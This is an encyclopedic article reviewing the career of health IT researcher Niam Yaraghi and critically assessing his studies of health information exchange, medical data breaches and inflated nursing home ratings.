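# Niam Yaraghi: career, health IT research and writing on AI in health care

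## Training and career

Niam Yaraghi is an associate professor of business technology at the University of Miami and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He studies which hospitals and doctors share medical records, what keeps others from sharing them, and how sharing affects the cost and quality of care. Brookings, on its profile page *Niam Yaraghi*, describes his subject as the business models and policies that encourage patients, providers, payers and regulators to share health information. Providers are the doctors, practices, hospitals and other organisations that deliver care, and payers are the insurers and public programmes that pay for it.

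Yaraghi came to AI policy through his work on medical records. Training a medical AI system requires patient data, and health care providers hold much of it and have their own reasons for not sharing it. In 2024 he wrote an article about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content, such as ChatGPT) in health care. By then he had spent more than a decade studying who releases medical data and why.

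### Medical records and the reluctance to share them

An electronic health record (EHR) is a provider's digital file of a patient's care. Each provider keeps its own, so a person who sees a family doctor, a cardiologist and an emergency department in the same year may have three files in three software systems. Interoperability is the ability of different record systems both to exchange data and to use what they receive. A hospital that receives a medication list as a scanned fax has the data, but its software cannot check a new prescription against that list.

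A health information exchange (HIE) is an organisation or network that lets separate providers see each other's patient records. The New York eHealth Collaborative, in *The Value of Health Information Exchange*, also uses the term for the sharing itself. Most of Yaraghi's work concerns regional organisations, and *The benefits of health information exchange platforms* (2015) explains how they operate. Hospitals, laboratories, radiology centres and pharmacies upload their patients' data to the HIE's database, and doctors search it and download what they need. The HIE runs the technology and manages patient privacy. Yaraghi calls this a multi-sided platform, the economist's term for a business that brings together groups who need each other, as a marketplace does with buyers and sellers. Such a platform is hard to start because doctors gain little from joining until hospitals and laboratories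 have uploaded useful data.

Patients and providers can also share records without a central database. Patients can keep their own electronic archive and grant access to it, or providers can send each other secure messages. Yaraghi's data, though, come largely from HEALTHeLINK, the regional HIE of Western New York, which had more than 3,300 members in 2015. Once a patient consents, members receive the records automatically in their own software or look them up through a web portal.

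The main privacy law in this field is HIPAA, a 1996 US law whose rules govern how providers, insurers and their contractors handle patient data. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT awarded $548 million to 56 states, territories and designated bodies to set up health information exchanges (HIEs), through which providers share records. Wider incentives for providers came to over $26 billion, according to a summary of Yaraghi's *A Sustainable Business Model for Health Information Exchange Platforms*. Yet Yaraghi reported that in 2015 most regional HIEs had failed to attract enough providers and still had no sustainable business model.

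Yaraghi (2015) disputed the common explanation that providers did not exchange records because their EHR systems were incompatible. He argued that they would not do so even with fully compatible systems, because the provider that shares bears the costs while most of the benefit goes to others. For example, if a hospital holds ten years of a patient's scans and the patient can take them anywhere, a competing hospital across town becomes a more convenient choice for the next procedure. The competitor can also skip tests that the first hospital has already done, which saves the patient and the insurer money but earns the first hospital nothing. Where payers reimburse each test separately, a hospital that receives other providers' records may even lose income if they show that it does not need to repeat a test.

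For some time, there was little evidence of how much this fear affects what doctors do. *Market Dynamics and Health Information Exchange*, a paper on the American Society of Health Economists' conference site, presents a theoretical model of physicians who weigh HIE membership against the patients they might lose by giving up control of the records. It notes anecdotal evidence of this threat but identifies no earlier study of it, particularly for physicians. Yaraghi's own early research found that competition affects how much practices use an HIE.

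In the Brookings Institution's *To advance health information exchange we need a health IT consortium*, Yaraghi argued that information blocking, the practice of withholding records from others who could use them, will persist unless Congress revises HIPAA and HITECH, a 2009 law that promoted electronic records. He wants the revised laws to let providers and electronic health record vendors charge fees for exchanging data. For this to work, the fee has to exceed what the provider expects to lose by sharing, which could be a large sum for a chronically ill patient who might otherwise return for years.

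### From industrial engineering to health policy

According to his CV, updated on September 11, 2025, Yaraghi earned a bachelor's in industrial engineering from Isfahan University of Technology in Iran, where he studied from 2002 to 2007, and a master's in project management and operational development from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2009. His first papers were about supplier selection and risk management, not medicine. In December 2009, he and a co-author won a best student paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis for a supplier selection model that took a vendor's environmental performance into account. His May 2015 CV also lists a 2011 article on what makes risk management systems succeed, which the current CV omits.

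Yaraghi began a PhD in Management Science and Systems at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2010. This business-school field applies mathematical models and statistics to organisations and their information systems. By April 2011 he had turned to health care. In a conference paper that month, he and three colleagues ranked the factors that make an electronic medical record system succeed, using the analytic hierarchy process, an engineering technique that compares factors in pairs. By December he was presenting work on how doctors influence one another to join a health information exchange (HIE).

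Yaraghi completed his doctorate in 2014 with the dissertation *Essays on Health Information Exchange: Adoption, Usage and Patient Privacy*. His slides *Health Information Exchange Adoption, Usage and Patient Privacy* have almost the same title and probably draw on the same work. They cover three papers about which practices join a health information exchange and how much they use it. One of the papers uses 500,000 observations of 2,100 physicians between July 2008 and July 2011. Patient privacy appears in the slides only as continuing research.

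The Brookings think tank hired Yaraghi as a fellow in its Center for Technology Innovation in 2014, before he held a faculty post. He wrote reports there for people who make or follow policy. The first was *The Emerging Revolution in Healthcare*, written with D. West in 2014, and two reports on health information exchanges (HIEs) followed in 2015. He also wrote about subjects outside medicine, including a 2017 report on the sharing economy.

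In 2017 he moved to the University of Connecticut as an assistant professor of operations and information management, but stayed on at Brookings as a nonresident fellow. A biography from this period, Silicon Flatirons' *Niam Yaraghi*, lists his continuing topics as HIEs, patient privacy, and health care rating systems. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, in *Dr. Niam Yaraghi*, also lists him as visiting faculty at its business school in Bengaluru, India, though this post is not on his CV.

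Yaraghi joined the University of Miami in the fall of 2020 as an assistant professor of business technology, one of six new faculty members listed in the university's *Miami Herbert adds six professors to ranks* (2020). Brookings made him a nonresident senior fellow in 2021. Miami gave him tenure and promoted him to associate professor in 2023. He took a secondary appointment in health management and policy that year and another in 2025, in informatics and health data sciences at the university's Miller School of Medicine. He has taught courses on digital transformation in health care, health informatics and big data, and more recently one on AI for business.

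The text of Yaraghi's Brookings Institution profile calls him a tenured associate professor, but the list of current positions beneath it includes "Assistant Professor of Business Technology". The list is out of date. His CV gives 2023 as the year of his promotion, and the University of Miami Business School still listed him as an associate professor on its 2026 faculty page.

Most descriptions of Yaraghi place him at the Miami Herbert Business School, which the University of Miami (2019) had named after the donors Patti and Allan Herbert. The school is now called the University of Miami Business School, but Yaraghi's post there did not change. According to The Miami Hurricane's *UM Business School drops Herbert name following death* (2026), the university and the Herbert family agreed after Allan Herbert's death in 2025 to revisit the couple's commitments and direct them to student scholarships.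 The University of Miami uses the new name in its notice of ten new tenure-track appointments.

### Is he an economist?

Yaraghi studies the economics of health care information technology, including who pays for a record system, who gains from it, and what would lead a hospital to change its decision. Brookings introduced him in 2015 as an expert on the subject, and the University of Miami described him in much the same way when it hired him. But his doctorate is in Management Science and Systems, and he has spent his academic career in departments of operations, information management and business technology.

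His publications show the same mix. Yaraghi's 2025 CV lists 25 journal articles, which he sorts into business journals (11), health policy and informatics journals (nine), and computing and engineering journals (five), with no heading for economics. R. Gopal co-wrote 16 of the 25 articles. The CV reports 1,506 citations and an h-index of 19, meaning that 19 of his works have at least 19 citations each.

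Yaraghi has also published outside health IT, on tweets from the 2011 Egyptian uprising, Russian influence operations, bots on a social media platform, and contracts that run on blockchains. Readers interested in his views on medical AI will mostly want his health care papers, since he has worked longest in that field and has data from inside the system.

### Grants, awards and citations in federal documents

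Yaraghi's CV gives a total of $474,284 in research grants.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | US Department of Health and Human Services, through MITRE | $24,000 | Policy and business framework for health IT |
| 2015 | California Health Care Foundation | $128,072 | Lessons from health care privacy breaches |
| 2016 | California Health Care Foundation | $95,000 | HIPAA rules and breaches at providers' contractors |
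| 2016 | David M. Rubenstein Grant | $95,000 | Regulation of ride sharing in India |
| 2016 | National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation | $60,712 | Possible manipulation of nursing home ratings |
| 2021 | University of Miami | $16,500 | Staff turnover in nursing homes |
| 2023 | National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation | $50,000 | Telehealth and the opioid crisis |
| 2023 | University of Miami | $5,000 | Effects of prescription-monitoring rules on neighbouring states |

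The California Health Care Foundation supplied $223,072 of Yaraghi's grant money, nearly half the total, all for work on privacy breaches. About 85 percent of the money dates from 2014 to 2016, when he was a full fellow at Brookings. None of the grants has AI as its stated subject. The small federal grant was a subcontract from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and supported a framework for the Office of the National Coordinator. A year later, Yaraghi published his assessment of the results of that office's $548 million in spending.

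Several of his awards are for health IT research. In 2015 he won the young researcher award at the Workshop on Health Information Technology and Economics for a study of HIE use in emergency departments, and a 2017 paper on pricing incentives for HIEs won an award for research in progress. He also held a privacy fellowship at George Mason University's law school in 2016. Later honours recognise his work in the broader field of information systems. In 2023 he won a best paper award for a study of nudging and filter bubbles that he wrote with three colleagues (Academy of Management, *#AOM2023 CTO Award Winners were announced during the Annual Business Meeting*, 2023).

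In 2025 he became a Distinguished Member of the Association for Information Systems, a title that recognizes service and membership more than research. According to its *AIS Distinguished Member List*, the association requires at least five years of continuous membership, a significant service role and one publication in an affiliated journal.

In his CV, Yaraghi also lists four documents that cite his research in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules and notices. Those from 2019 and 2020 deal with patients' access to their data and with information blocking, both close to his central subject. One from 2023 covers algorithm transparency among other topics, and one from 2024 concerns access to sensitive personal data. He takes these citations as a sign of significant influence on national policy. That is a generous reading, because an agency can cite a study without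 adopting its advice, and he gives the document numbers but not the studies cited or the points they supported.

### Consulting

Yaraghi advises some organisations in the industry he studies. Three of the seven consulting clients listed in his 2025 CV are health information exchanges: HEALTHeLINK, Connecticut's CONNIE and Abu Dhabi's Malaffi. The others are Surescripts, which runs an electronic prescribing platform; Amida Technology Solutions, a health IT consulting firm; and two startups, Mybonum and WiseCare. The list gives no fees or dates, so it is unclear which engagements overlapped with which publications.

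HEALTHeLINK has also supplied data for Yaraghi's research. In a footnote to his 2015 report on HIEs, he disclosed that he was its unpaid scientific advisor. HEALTHeLINK ran the trials in that report as internal quality projects and removed patients' identities from the data before he analysed it. Healthcare Innovation's *Brookings Scholar Touts Recent HIE Study as “Economically Significant”* (2017) describes a later study that also used HEALTHeLINK data. HIEs benefit from evidence that they save money, so the connection is relevant when weighing his results.

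## Studies of health information exchange

Yaraghi's main studies of HIEs all use data from HEALTHeLINK. Its logs record which practices joined, when, and whose records they opened, so he could study what doctors did as well as what they said in surveys. But nearly all his findings about HIEs come from Western New York, where participation is unusually high and the state has spent heavily on health IT.

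### Why practices join

A product has a network effect when its value to each user depends on who else uses it. The effect is direct within one group of users, as with telephones, and indirect between groups, as when more shoppers draw more shops to a marketplace.

Patients' consent creates part of the effect in HEALTHeLINK because the practices that join also collect it. Suppose a family practice joins and 900 of its patients consent. A cardiologist who already belongs to the HIE and treats 200 of them can then look up their hospital stays and test results. If a kidney clinic joins next and obtains consent from another 100 of the cardiologist's patients, the cardiologist has 300 usable files without doing anything. A dermatologist who treats only ten of these patients gains much less.

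Yaraghi and his co-authors first estimated such effects in a 2013 paper, using the Bass model, a standard formula for how a new product spreads. If M doctors could join and N already have, the number who join in the next period is:

(p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

Here p stands for the influence of advertising and other outside sources, and q for imitation of earlier members. With 1,000 doctors, 200 members, p = 0.01 and q = 0.3, another 56 join. With 400 members, 78 join, although fewer doctors remain to recruit. The team used separate coefficients for primary care doctors and specialists and added imitation across the two groups. In his slides, Yaraghi reports that influence between the groups was stronger than influence within them, and that primary care doctors did the most to bring specialists in.

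The follow-up, *Professional and Geographical Network Effects on Health Information Exchange Growth* (2014), examined whether professional and geographical closeness between doctors affects HIE adoption. The team clustered medical specialties by the proportion of patients they shared. Doctors responded to adoption by others in their own cluster, but clusters with few patients in common had little effect on each other. Urban doctors responded to marketing and showed no network effect, while rural doctors responded to word of mouth and followed the urban doctors. Yaraghi concluded that an HIE should sign up urban primary care doctors first, then the specialties that share the most patients with them.

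In *Health Information Exchange as a Multisided Platform*, Yaraghi, Du, Sharman and colleagues (2015) shifted their focus from groups of doctors to individual practices. They followed 2,054 physicians in 430 practices for three years, using more than half a million transactions on patient records. They mapped one network of practices that share patients and another of practices that share doctors, and found that a practice's place in each affected whether it joined the HIE and how much it used it. Practices that received more patients from others used it more. Small practices tended to follow the large ones they shared doctors with. The labour a practice put in also mattered, and Yaraghi calls nurses the real end-users and says they should get the training.

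He also advised HIEs to recruit large practices first. But Miller and Tucker, two economists whose 2014 work Yaraghi cites, found that recruiting the biggest users is not the best way to attract small ones to an HIE. It is hard to tell from his data which view is right, because when connected practices join within months of each other, one may have copied the other, or the same salesperson may have visited both. The data also come from the HIE's early years, when there was less in the database to look up.

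### The emergency department trials

Network effects explain why a practice might join an HIE, but insurers and governments want to know whether joining saves money. This was hard to measure in earlier studies because doctors rarely looked up patients' records. In two of the studies that Yaraghi reviewed, doctors did so in about 6 and 7 percent of emergency visits. They also tend to look up the sickest patients, who need more care anyway. One Texas study found that patients whose records doctors had opened went on to have more emergency visits and hospital stays.

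In *An Empirical analysis of the financial benefits of health information exchange*, Yaraghi (2015) used a trial that avoided this problem by having someone other than the clinician search the records. From March 27 to May 24, 2014, HEALTHeLINK placed medical liaisons, led by a registered nurse, in a suburban emergency department. They shadowed certain clinicians on every shift, searched the HIE for each consenting patient and showed the clinician the relevant history on a tablet. Yaraghi compared 698 of these patients with 1,275 treated by other clinicians without a search. He used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, and adjusted for age, sex, past medical records and the treating clinician. After adjustment, a search was associated with 52 percent fewer laboratory tests and 36 percent fewer radiology examinations.

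HEALTHeLINK then repeated the trial in two urban emergency departments and improved the design by having the same clinicians treat patients with and without the liaisons. The table shows the averages per patient beside the adjusted estimates.

| Emergency department (2014) | Patients with / without search | Laboratory tests, with / without | Adjusted change | Radiology exams, with / without | Adjusted change |
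|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban, March to May | 698 / 1,275 | 14.18 / 15.39 | −52% | 1.81 / 2.30 | −36% |
| First urban, August to September | 310 / 278 | 22.10 / 21.45 | −25% | 3.12 / 3.68 | −26% |
| Second urban, October to December | 157 / 381 | 12.68 / 27.41 | none | 1.14 / 3.92 | −47% |

(The radiology coefficients in the first two rows in fact imply reductions of 35 and 24 percent.)

The laboratory results are hard to trust. In the suburban department the raw averages differ by only 8 percent, a gap that chance could explain, so the 52 percent figure comes almost entirely from the adjustment. The regression includes a separate term for each of six shadowed clinicians, and all six terms are positive, which means that in the model these clinicians order more tests than their colleagues. For three of them the term is larger than the effect of the search, so the model predicts more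 laboratory tests for their patients than for similar patients in the comparison group. Yaraghi later wrote that different clinicians treated the two groups. If so, the data offer no good way to separate the effect of a search from the habits of the doctor who received it.

The urban trials fix that weakness, but they disagree on laboratory tests. In the second department, patients in the search group averaged less than half as many tests as the others before adjustment, but the adjusted effect was zero. Yaraghi suggests that old laboratory results may not replace new ones in heart or stroke patients, whose readings change by the minute. Missing data may also have affected the result. He dropped patients whose records lacked any of the control variables, which in that department removed 146 of the 303 patients in the search group but only 37 of the 418 in the other, so the remaining patients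 may not have been comparable.

Yaraghi argues that the design establishes a causal link because neither doctor nor patient chose whether a search took place. This improves on studies of voluntary use, but HEALTHeLINK did not assign patients at random, and he had no diagnosis codes or measure of how urgent each case was. The study also departed from randomisation by leaving out comparison patients whose doctors searched the HIE themselves. He says this could only make the effect look smaller, which may be right but does not address the other differences between the groups. The evidence is better for radiology, where the averages fell in all three departments. The liaisons probably reduced imaging by an uncertain amount, and their effect on laboratory tests is unknown.

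Despite its title, the suburban study counts procedures rather than dollars, and it does not subtract the liaisons' wages. Yaraghi acknowledges that a hospital that only gives its doctors a login should expect a smaller benefit.

### Referrals and competition

Hospitals and practices that fear losing patients might still join an exchange if membership brought them new ones. Eftekhari, Yaraghi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *Impact of Health Information Exchange Adoption on Referral Patterns*. They expected members to prefer referring patients to one another, because a doctor who refers a patient to a non-member has to gather and send the hospital, laboratory and radiology records, while another member can open them directly.

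The team combined HEALTHeLINK's joining dates with Medicare's yearly counts of referrals between doctors around Buffalo from 2009 to 2012. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in referrals among doctors who joined with the change over the same years among those who had not. If joiners went from 20 to 35 referrals and the others from 20 to 25, the estimated effect of joining would be ten referrals. Because large, well-equipped practices joined more often, the team first matched practices on size, location, use of electronic records and similar traits. That left 354 doctors, of whom 227 joined during the period.

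Joining the exchange raised referrals sent to other members by about 45 percent and referrals received from them by about 46 percent (coefficients of 0.37 and 0.38). The first coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so the true effect on referrals sent could be anywhere from almost nothing to a doubling. The effects were larger for doctors outside the area's two integrated delivery systems, which are networks of providers that already coordinate care. This fits the team's explanation, since doctors inside these systems have other ways to share records. The team also tested for changes in referrals before doctors joined and found none in the main sample.

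The team had also predicted that members would send fewer patients to non-members, but the study did not detect a fall. The estimate was a fall of 3 percent, indistinguishable from zero, though the margin of error allows a fall of about 15 percent, so a loss to non-members is possible. Even so, the University at Buffalo School of Management's announcement, *The ‘haves and have-nots’ of health information exchanges* (2022), quoted co-author Ramesh as saying that members gain "at the expense of" doctors who have not joined, and Digital Health Insights (2022) repeated the point as a finding. The paper is more careful in places and refers to a potential split in the market.

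Interviews with eight HEALTHeLINK members suggest why old habits persisted. One said that arranging a referral now took five days, down from 30 by fax and telephone. But others said that they chose specialists they trusted, whether or not those specialists were members, and one remarked that the local doctors go to parties together. The team had picked early and heavy users with help from HEALTHeLINK's managers, so the interviewees were likely to think well of it. The referral data cover only Medicare patients, most of them over 65, and show when a practice joined but not whether its doctors used the HIE.

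An HIE exposes practices to more competition by making it easier for patients to leave, but it also seems to bring members more referrals from each other. If enough of a specialist's referrals come from members, staying out becomes risky. The team did find that practices receiving a larger proportion of their referrals from members joined sooner.

### Do patients agree because their doctors ask?

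New York requires an HIE to obtain a patient's consent before it shares any records, a rule known as opt-in. The federal guidance in *What Type of Patient Choice Exists Under HIPAA?* lets providers offer opt-in, opt-out (sharing unless the patient objects) or a combination, and does not require them to offer a choice at all. New York's rule makes it easy for a doctor to keep a patient's records from rivals by never asking for consent.

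Yaraghi, Gopal and Ramesh (2019), in *Doctors’ Orders or Patients’ Preferences?*, examined the actual decisions of 12,444 patients at 186 practices. The practices never asked 965 of them (about 8 percent), and 709 of the 11,479 they did ask (about 6 percent) refused. The researchers modelled the practice's decision to ask and the patient's response in sequence, because a patient's preference is unknown until the practice asks. They used a bivariate probit, which estimates both decisions together and allows for unobserved factors that might influence both.

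Practices were more likely to ask when many of their patients also had records from other providers, which gave the practices more to gain from looking them up. Patients were more likely to agree when they had more records and more doctors. Those with records from a psychiatrist or behavioural health specialist were less likely to agree, but this result disappeared when the researchers reran the model on a smaller sample with a higher proportion of refusals.

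The researchers conclude that patients weigh risks and benefits for themselves and do not simply follow their doctors. The evidence for this is thin. About 94 percent of the patients agreed when asked, which would also be expected if most people go along with such requests. The researchers had no record of what any doctor recommended, so they used a practice's estimated likelihood of asking as a proxy for how strongly it urged consent. By that measure, a practice where a receptionist handed everyone a form would count as strongly recommending it. The researchers also lacked diagnoses, so severe illness might explain both why some patients saw many doctors and why they agreed to share their information.

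Practices in more competitive areas were no less likely to ask for consent, a result that bears on Yaraghi's argument that providers withhold records for fear of losing patients. Yaraghi and colleagues take this to mean that such fears do not hold practices back, although they cite earlier research in which for-profit hospitals and those with small market shares were less likely to take part in exchange. The findings could both be right, because every practice in the consent study had already joined HEALTHeLINK, and those most worried about competitors may never have joined. Fear of losing patients may affect the decision to join more than what a practice does afterwards.

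### The 2015 business model

Yaraghi sees the main obstacle to HIEs as economic. *How to Make Health Information Exchange Platforms Sustainable* (Yaraghi, 2015) proposes two products that an HIE could sell to finance itself. Providers would pay for real-time data about the patients they are treating. Drug companies, insurers and organisations that earn more by keeping patients healthy would pay for analysis of the pooled data. A shared savings programme would then give the HIE and the providers that use it part of the money that exchange saves.

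The last part is meant to compensate hospitals for the income they lose when they skip a test. If a search makes a $500 scan unnecessary, for example, the insurer might keep $250 of the saving, pay the hospital $150 and pay the HIE $100. If the scan would have cost the hospital $400 to perform, the hospital loses $100 of profit and comes out $50 ahead. If it would have cost only $200, the hospital loses $300 of profit and would still earn more by doing the scan. The scheme works only when the payment exceeds the lost profit, and one more scan often costs a hospital little once it has bought the equipment.

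Yaraghi expected such an HIE to outlast public grants because those who benefited from it would fund it for as long as they benefited. Parts of the idea were already in use. In *A new business model for HIE?*, Miliard pointed to Maine's HealthInfoNet, which had begun to sell near-real-time data for predictive analytics. Managed Healthcare Executive's *New care models and federal requirements motivate HIE stakeholders* quoted the director of a Southern California exchange, who called the exchange "entirely self-sustained" on participants' fees.

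One objection to Yaraghi's plan is that an HIE is a public good, which people can benefit from without paying. eHI's *The Rise of the Private Health Information Exchange* lists this among the reasons HIEs struggle for money, and notes that insurers probably gain the most but rarely pay when an exchange is starting up. The objection applies to only part of the plan. An HIE can charge practices for access because it can withhold records from those that have not paid. But it cannot stop an insurer from saving money when a hospital skips a scan, and Yaraghi wants insurers to share that saving. They would first have to agree on its size, which they could dispute because the estimated cut in laboratory tests in his own trials ranged from nothing to 52 percent.

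HEALTHeLINK did not use this model. Yaraghi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it charged medical providers nothing because state and local governments funded it. They called it financially sustainable and said that only a quarter of US exchanges described themselves that way. Third Way's *A Lifetime Electronic Health Record for Every American* cites a survey in which about half the states reported difficulty keeping exchanges going as the first federal money ran out. *Business Models and Strategy Increasingly Vital*, from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, describes research that classes exchanges in Santa Barbara and Washington, D.C., as financial failures and the Indiana Health Information Exchange as a success, and attributes much of the difference to the design of the business model. This supports Yaraghi's emphasis on revenue, though not his particular formula.

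### Exchange in 2025 and 2026

Health information exchanges still receive public money, though its form has changed since Yaraghi made his proposal. The special federal matching funds for exchanges under HITECH ended in September 2021, and states have since been able to claim Medicaid matching funds for exchange services that support Medicaid. Exchanges combine such funds with fees from hospitals, insurers and other members, so self-sufficient exchanges of the kind Yaraghi described are still not the norm.

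The connections have changed more. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a federally backed set of rules for linking health data networks nationwide, began operating in December 2023. A hospital can now get distant records through a national network, sometimes one run by its EHR vendor, without belonging to a regional HIE. This helps patients who travel or move, but it gives hospitals less reason to pay a regional exchange just to fetch records. The analysis Yaraghi wanted HIEs to sell may therefore matter more to their income than it did in 2015.

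Consent has remained complicated as networks have grown. The Sequoia Project, the nonprofit that coordinates TEFCA for the federal government, set up a working group on the problem in January 2024. Its *Moving Towards Computable Consent* (2025) describes the difficulty of recording patients' preferences, passing them on automatically, and applying them to individual items in a record while obeying privacy rules that differ by state, territory and tribe. The choice that Yaraghi studied in Western New York was close to a yes or no on one form. A national network has to honour that choice even in places where the law has never required asking patients for consent.

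## Studies of data breaches, nursing home ratings and hospital prices

Yaraghi has also tested whether government rules change what health care organisations do. Three of these studies concern a law that made contractors liable for losing patient data, Medicare's public ratings of nursing homes, and a requirement that hospitals publish their prices.

### Data breaches

For *Hackers, phishers, and disappearing thumb drives*, a 2016 Brookings report, Yaraghi interviewed key staff at 22 hospitals, insurers and contractors that had each suffered a data breach in the previous two years. Nearly 1,500 breaches over six years may have exposed the medical data of more than 155 million Americans.

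He gave several reasons why health care was so exposed to data breaches. Stolen medical files keep their value because details such as a patient's date of birth can't be changed, whereas a bank can reverse a fraudulent charge and send a new card. Many people need access to the files, and organisations keep them for a long time. Hospitals had also adopted electronic records late and in a hurry, and had little financial reason to protect them.

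The federal Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, investigates breaches but did not publish the details, so other hospitals could not learn from them. In Brookings' *Patient privacy*, Yaraghi called on the office to publish them and to accredit private firms that would inspect organisations before a breach occurred. In the long run he put more hope in insurance. An insurer that has to pay for a breach has a reason to audit its client, and the client can lower its premium by fixing the problems the audit finds. He conceded to MedCity News that the market for such policies was not yet mature. His interviews are a good source of explanations, but they test those explanations only weakly because he had no comparison group of organisations that had avoided a breach.

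The HIPAA Omnibus rules of 2013 had already strengthened the financial incentives for contractors. HIPAA's penalties had previously applied to providers, insurers and the clearing houses that process their transactions, but not to "business associates", the accounting firms, technology consultants and other contractors that handle patient data for them. The new rules made business associates directly liable for civil and criminal penalties and gave them until September 23 of that year to comply.

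Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, examined whether breaches at business associates fell after HIPAA rules were extended to them. They used the government's public list of breaches affecting more than 500 people, which had 1,819 entries from October 2009 to January 2017, including 279 at business associates. Health care providers, which HIPAA already covered, served as the control group. Breaches at business associates fell from an average of 3.57 a month to 2.84, while those at providers rose from 13.27 to 22.57. Yaraghi and Gopal credit the rules with the difference between these changes, about ten breaches a month.

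More than nine-tenths of that effect comes from the increase in breaches at providers. The fall at business associates was small enough to be due to chance. The calculation assumes that, without the rules, business associates would have had as many additional breaches as providers, who started with almost four times as many. Breaches at providers rose by 70 percent. If those at business associates had risen by the same percentage, they would have reached about six a month, and the rules would have prevented about three a month instead of ten.

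Yaraghi and Gopal's main estimate uses a better method, an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. They estimate that the rules prevented 165 breaches, or about four a month. The model also provides the best evidence that business associates themselves improved, since their breaches were rising slightly before the deadline and fell by about 0.15 a month afterwards. In the journal version, *The Role of HIPAA Omnibus Rules in Reducing the Frequency of Medical Data Breaches*, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) extended the data to August 2017 and raised the estimate to 180. The Brookings version concludes that the policy achieved its goal, while the journal abstract concludes only that it "may have been" successful.

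The claim that the rules protected nearly 17 million people is weaker still. That figure is 165 breaches multiplied by the average number of people affected, 102,563, and a few enormous breaches dominate that average. Ignatovski's later *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (2026) found that the median breach involving a business associate affected 4,483 people.

The Omnibus rules also changed the test for a reportable breach from one based on the risk of harm to one based on whether data had been compromised, according to Bloomberg Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Reshapes Landscape for Health Care Privacy, Security Compliance*. If providers reported more incidents as a result, the gap between the two groups would have widened even without business associates becoming more careful.

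Ignatovski's longer series gives little support for a lasting effect. He counted 6,612 breaches through 2025, including those that a provider reported but that involved a business associate. The share involving business associates was 22.1 percent before the rules and 20.9 percent from 2014 to 2019, then rose to 36.6 percent from 2020. Yaraghi and Gopal's data stop in 2017, when the share was 12.8 percent, the lowest in the series. Breaches involving business associates almost doubled the next year, from 46 to 90. Ignatovski cannot rule out that the rules slowed an increase, and business associates now hold far more patient data than they did in 2013. The rules may have helped for a few years, but the data do not support a figure as exact as 165 or 180.

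### Nursing home ratings

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, gives each of the country's roughly 15,700 nursing homes a public rating of one to five stars. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, introduced the ratings after a 2007 congressional hearing at which a senator complained that it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, describe how CMS calculated them:

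1. Independent inspectors visited the home, and CMS gave it one to five stars for the result.
2. The home reported its own staffing and measures of the quality of its care. CMS gave each of these a separate star rating.
3. CMS took the inspection stars, added one star for each self-reported rating of five, and subtracted one for each self-reported rating of one.

The study follows one home, chosen at random, through 2009:

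| Month | Inspection | Quality measures | Staffing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| July | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A new inspection raised the rating in June. It rose again in July, without another inspection, because the home reported better quality measures. A home with three stars from inspectors could reach five overall if it reported top scores in both other areas.

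Those stars were associated with higher profits. Three-star homes in California made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, and five-star homes made $16.88. For a full home of average size, with 87 residents, the difference is about $204,000 a year. Better-rated homes may also earn more for other reasons.

Han and colleagues checked records of 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013 to see whether some had exaggerated their reports. Over those years the proportion of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 percent, while inspection ratings stayed much the same. According to Chief Healthcare Executive, CMS grades inspections within each state and gives five stars only to the top 10 percent. Inspection stars could therefore hardly rise even if every home improved, which weakens the contrast as evidence of exaggeration.

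The team also found that homes with more to gain financially were more likely to raise their ratings through self-reporting. This result partly follows from how the study measured possible gain, which is zero for a home with five inspection stars, because it cannot rise any further, and highest for a home with three, because it can rise by two.

Their next comparison is more persuasive. If homes reported honestly, those with good inspections should also tend to report good staffing and care. Within the same year, the correlation was only about 0.2, and self-reported scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.094) with the next year's inspection. These low correlations suggest that families could learn little from the added stars about what inspectors would find, but they do not prove dishonesty, because inspections and quality measures cover different aspects of care.

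The team used complaints to the state health department as an outside check. Among homes with five stars overall, those with three inspection stars averaged about 4.1 complaints, and those with five inspection stars averaged about 2.4. At most inspection ratings, homes that gained stars through self-reporting had about as many complaints as homes that did not. However, homes with four inspection stars that rose to five through self-reporting had significantly fewer complaints than those that did not, as one would expect if their reports were accurate.

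To estimate how many homes inflated their reports, the team first picked out records that looked honest, meaning that the overall rating had not risen after self-reporting and complaints were below the median for homes with similar self-reported scores. They used these 1,345 records to build a model that predicted ratings from a home's size, ownership, financial incentive and similar traits. They then applied the model to the other 3,033 records and flagged those with ratings above the top of the model's predicted range. This flagged 184 records, or 6 percent, and a looser threshold flagged 379. The journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), gives a range of 6 to 8.5 percent.

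Those percentages refer to the suspect group. The 184 records make up about 4 percent of all the records, each of which covers one home in one year. But UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* (2017) reported that at least 6 percent of nursing homes inflated their measures.

The method also has trouble distinguishing homes that cheated from homes that were good. The model learns what is normal from homes whose ratings did not rise, so it has no examples of homes that earned an extra star. The complaint test appears to count complaints without adjusting for the number of residents. If so, large homes would seldom qualify as honest, which may help explain why size was one of the strongest predictors of inflation. The authors acknowledge that they never observed a false report directly. Their list is a reasonable guide to which homes to audit first, but a poor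 estimate of how many cheated.

The same authors proposed an audit system in *Catching Them Red-handed* (2019). They modelled how homes would respond to the chance of being caught and tested the model on the California data. They found that, without audits, fewer homes would be able to inflate their ratings if CMS inspected staffing instead of what it inspected at the time. If CMS kept its existing inspections, they concluded, it should also audit the self-reported data. They recommended a moderate audit policy to balance cost and efficient detection.

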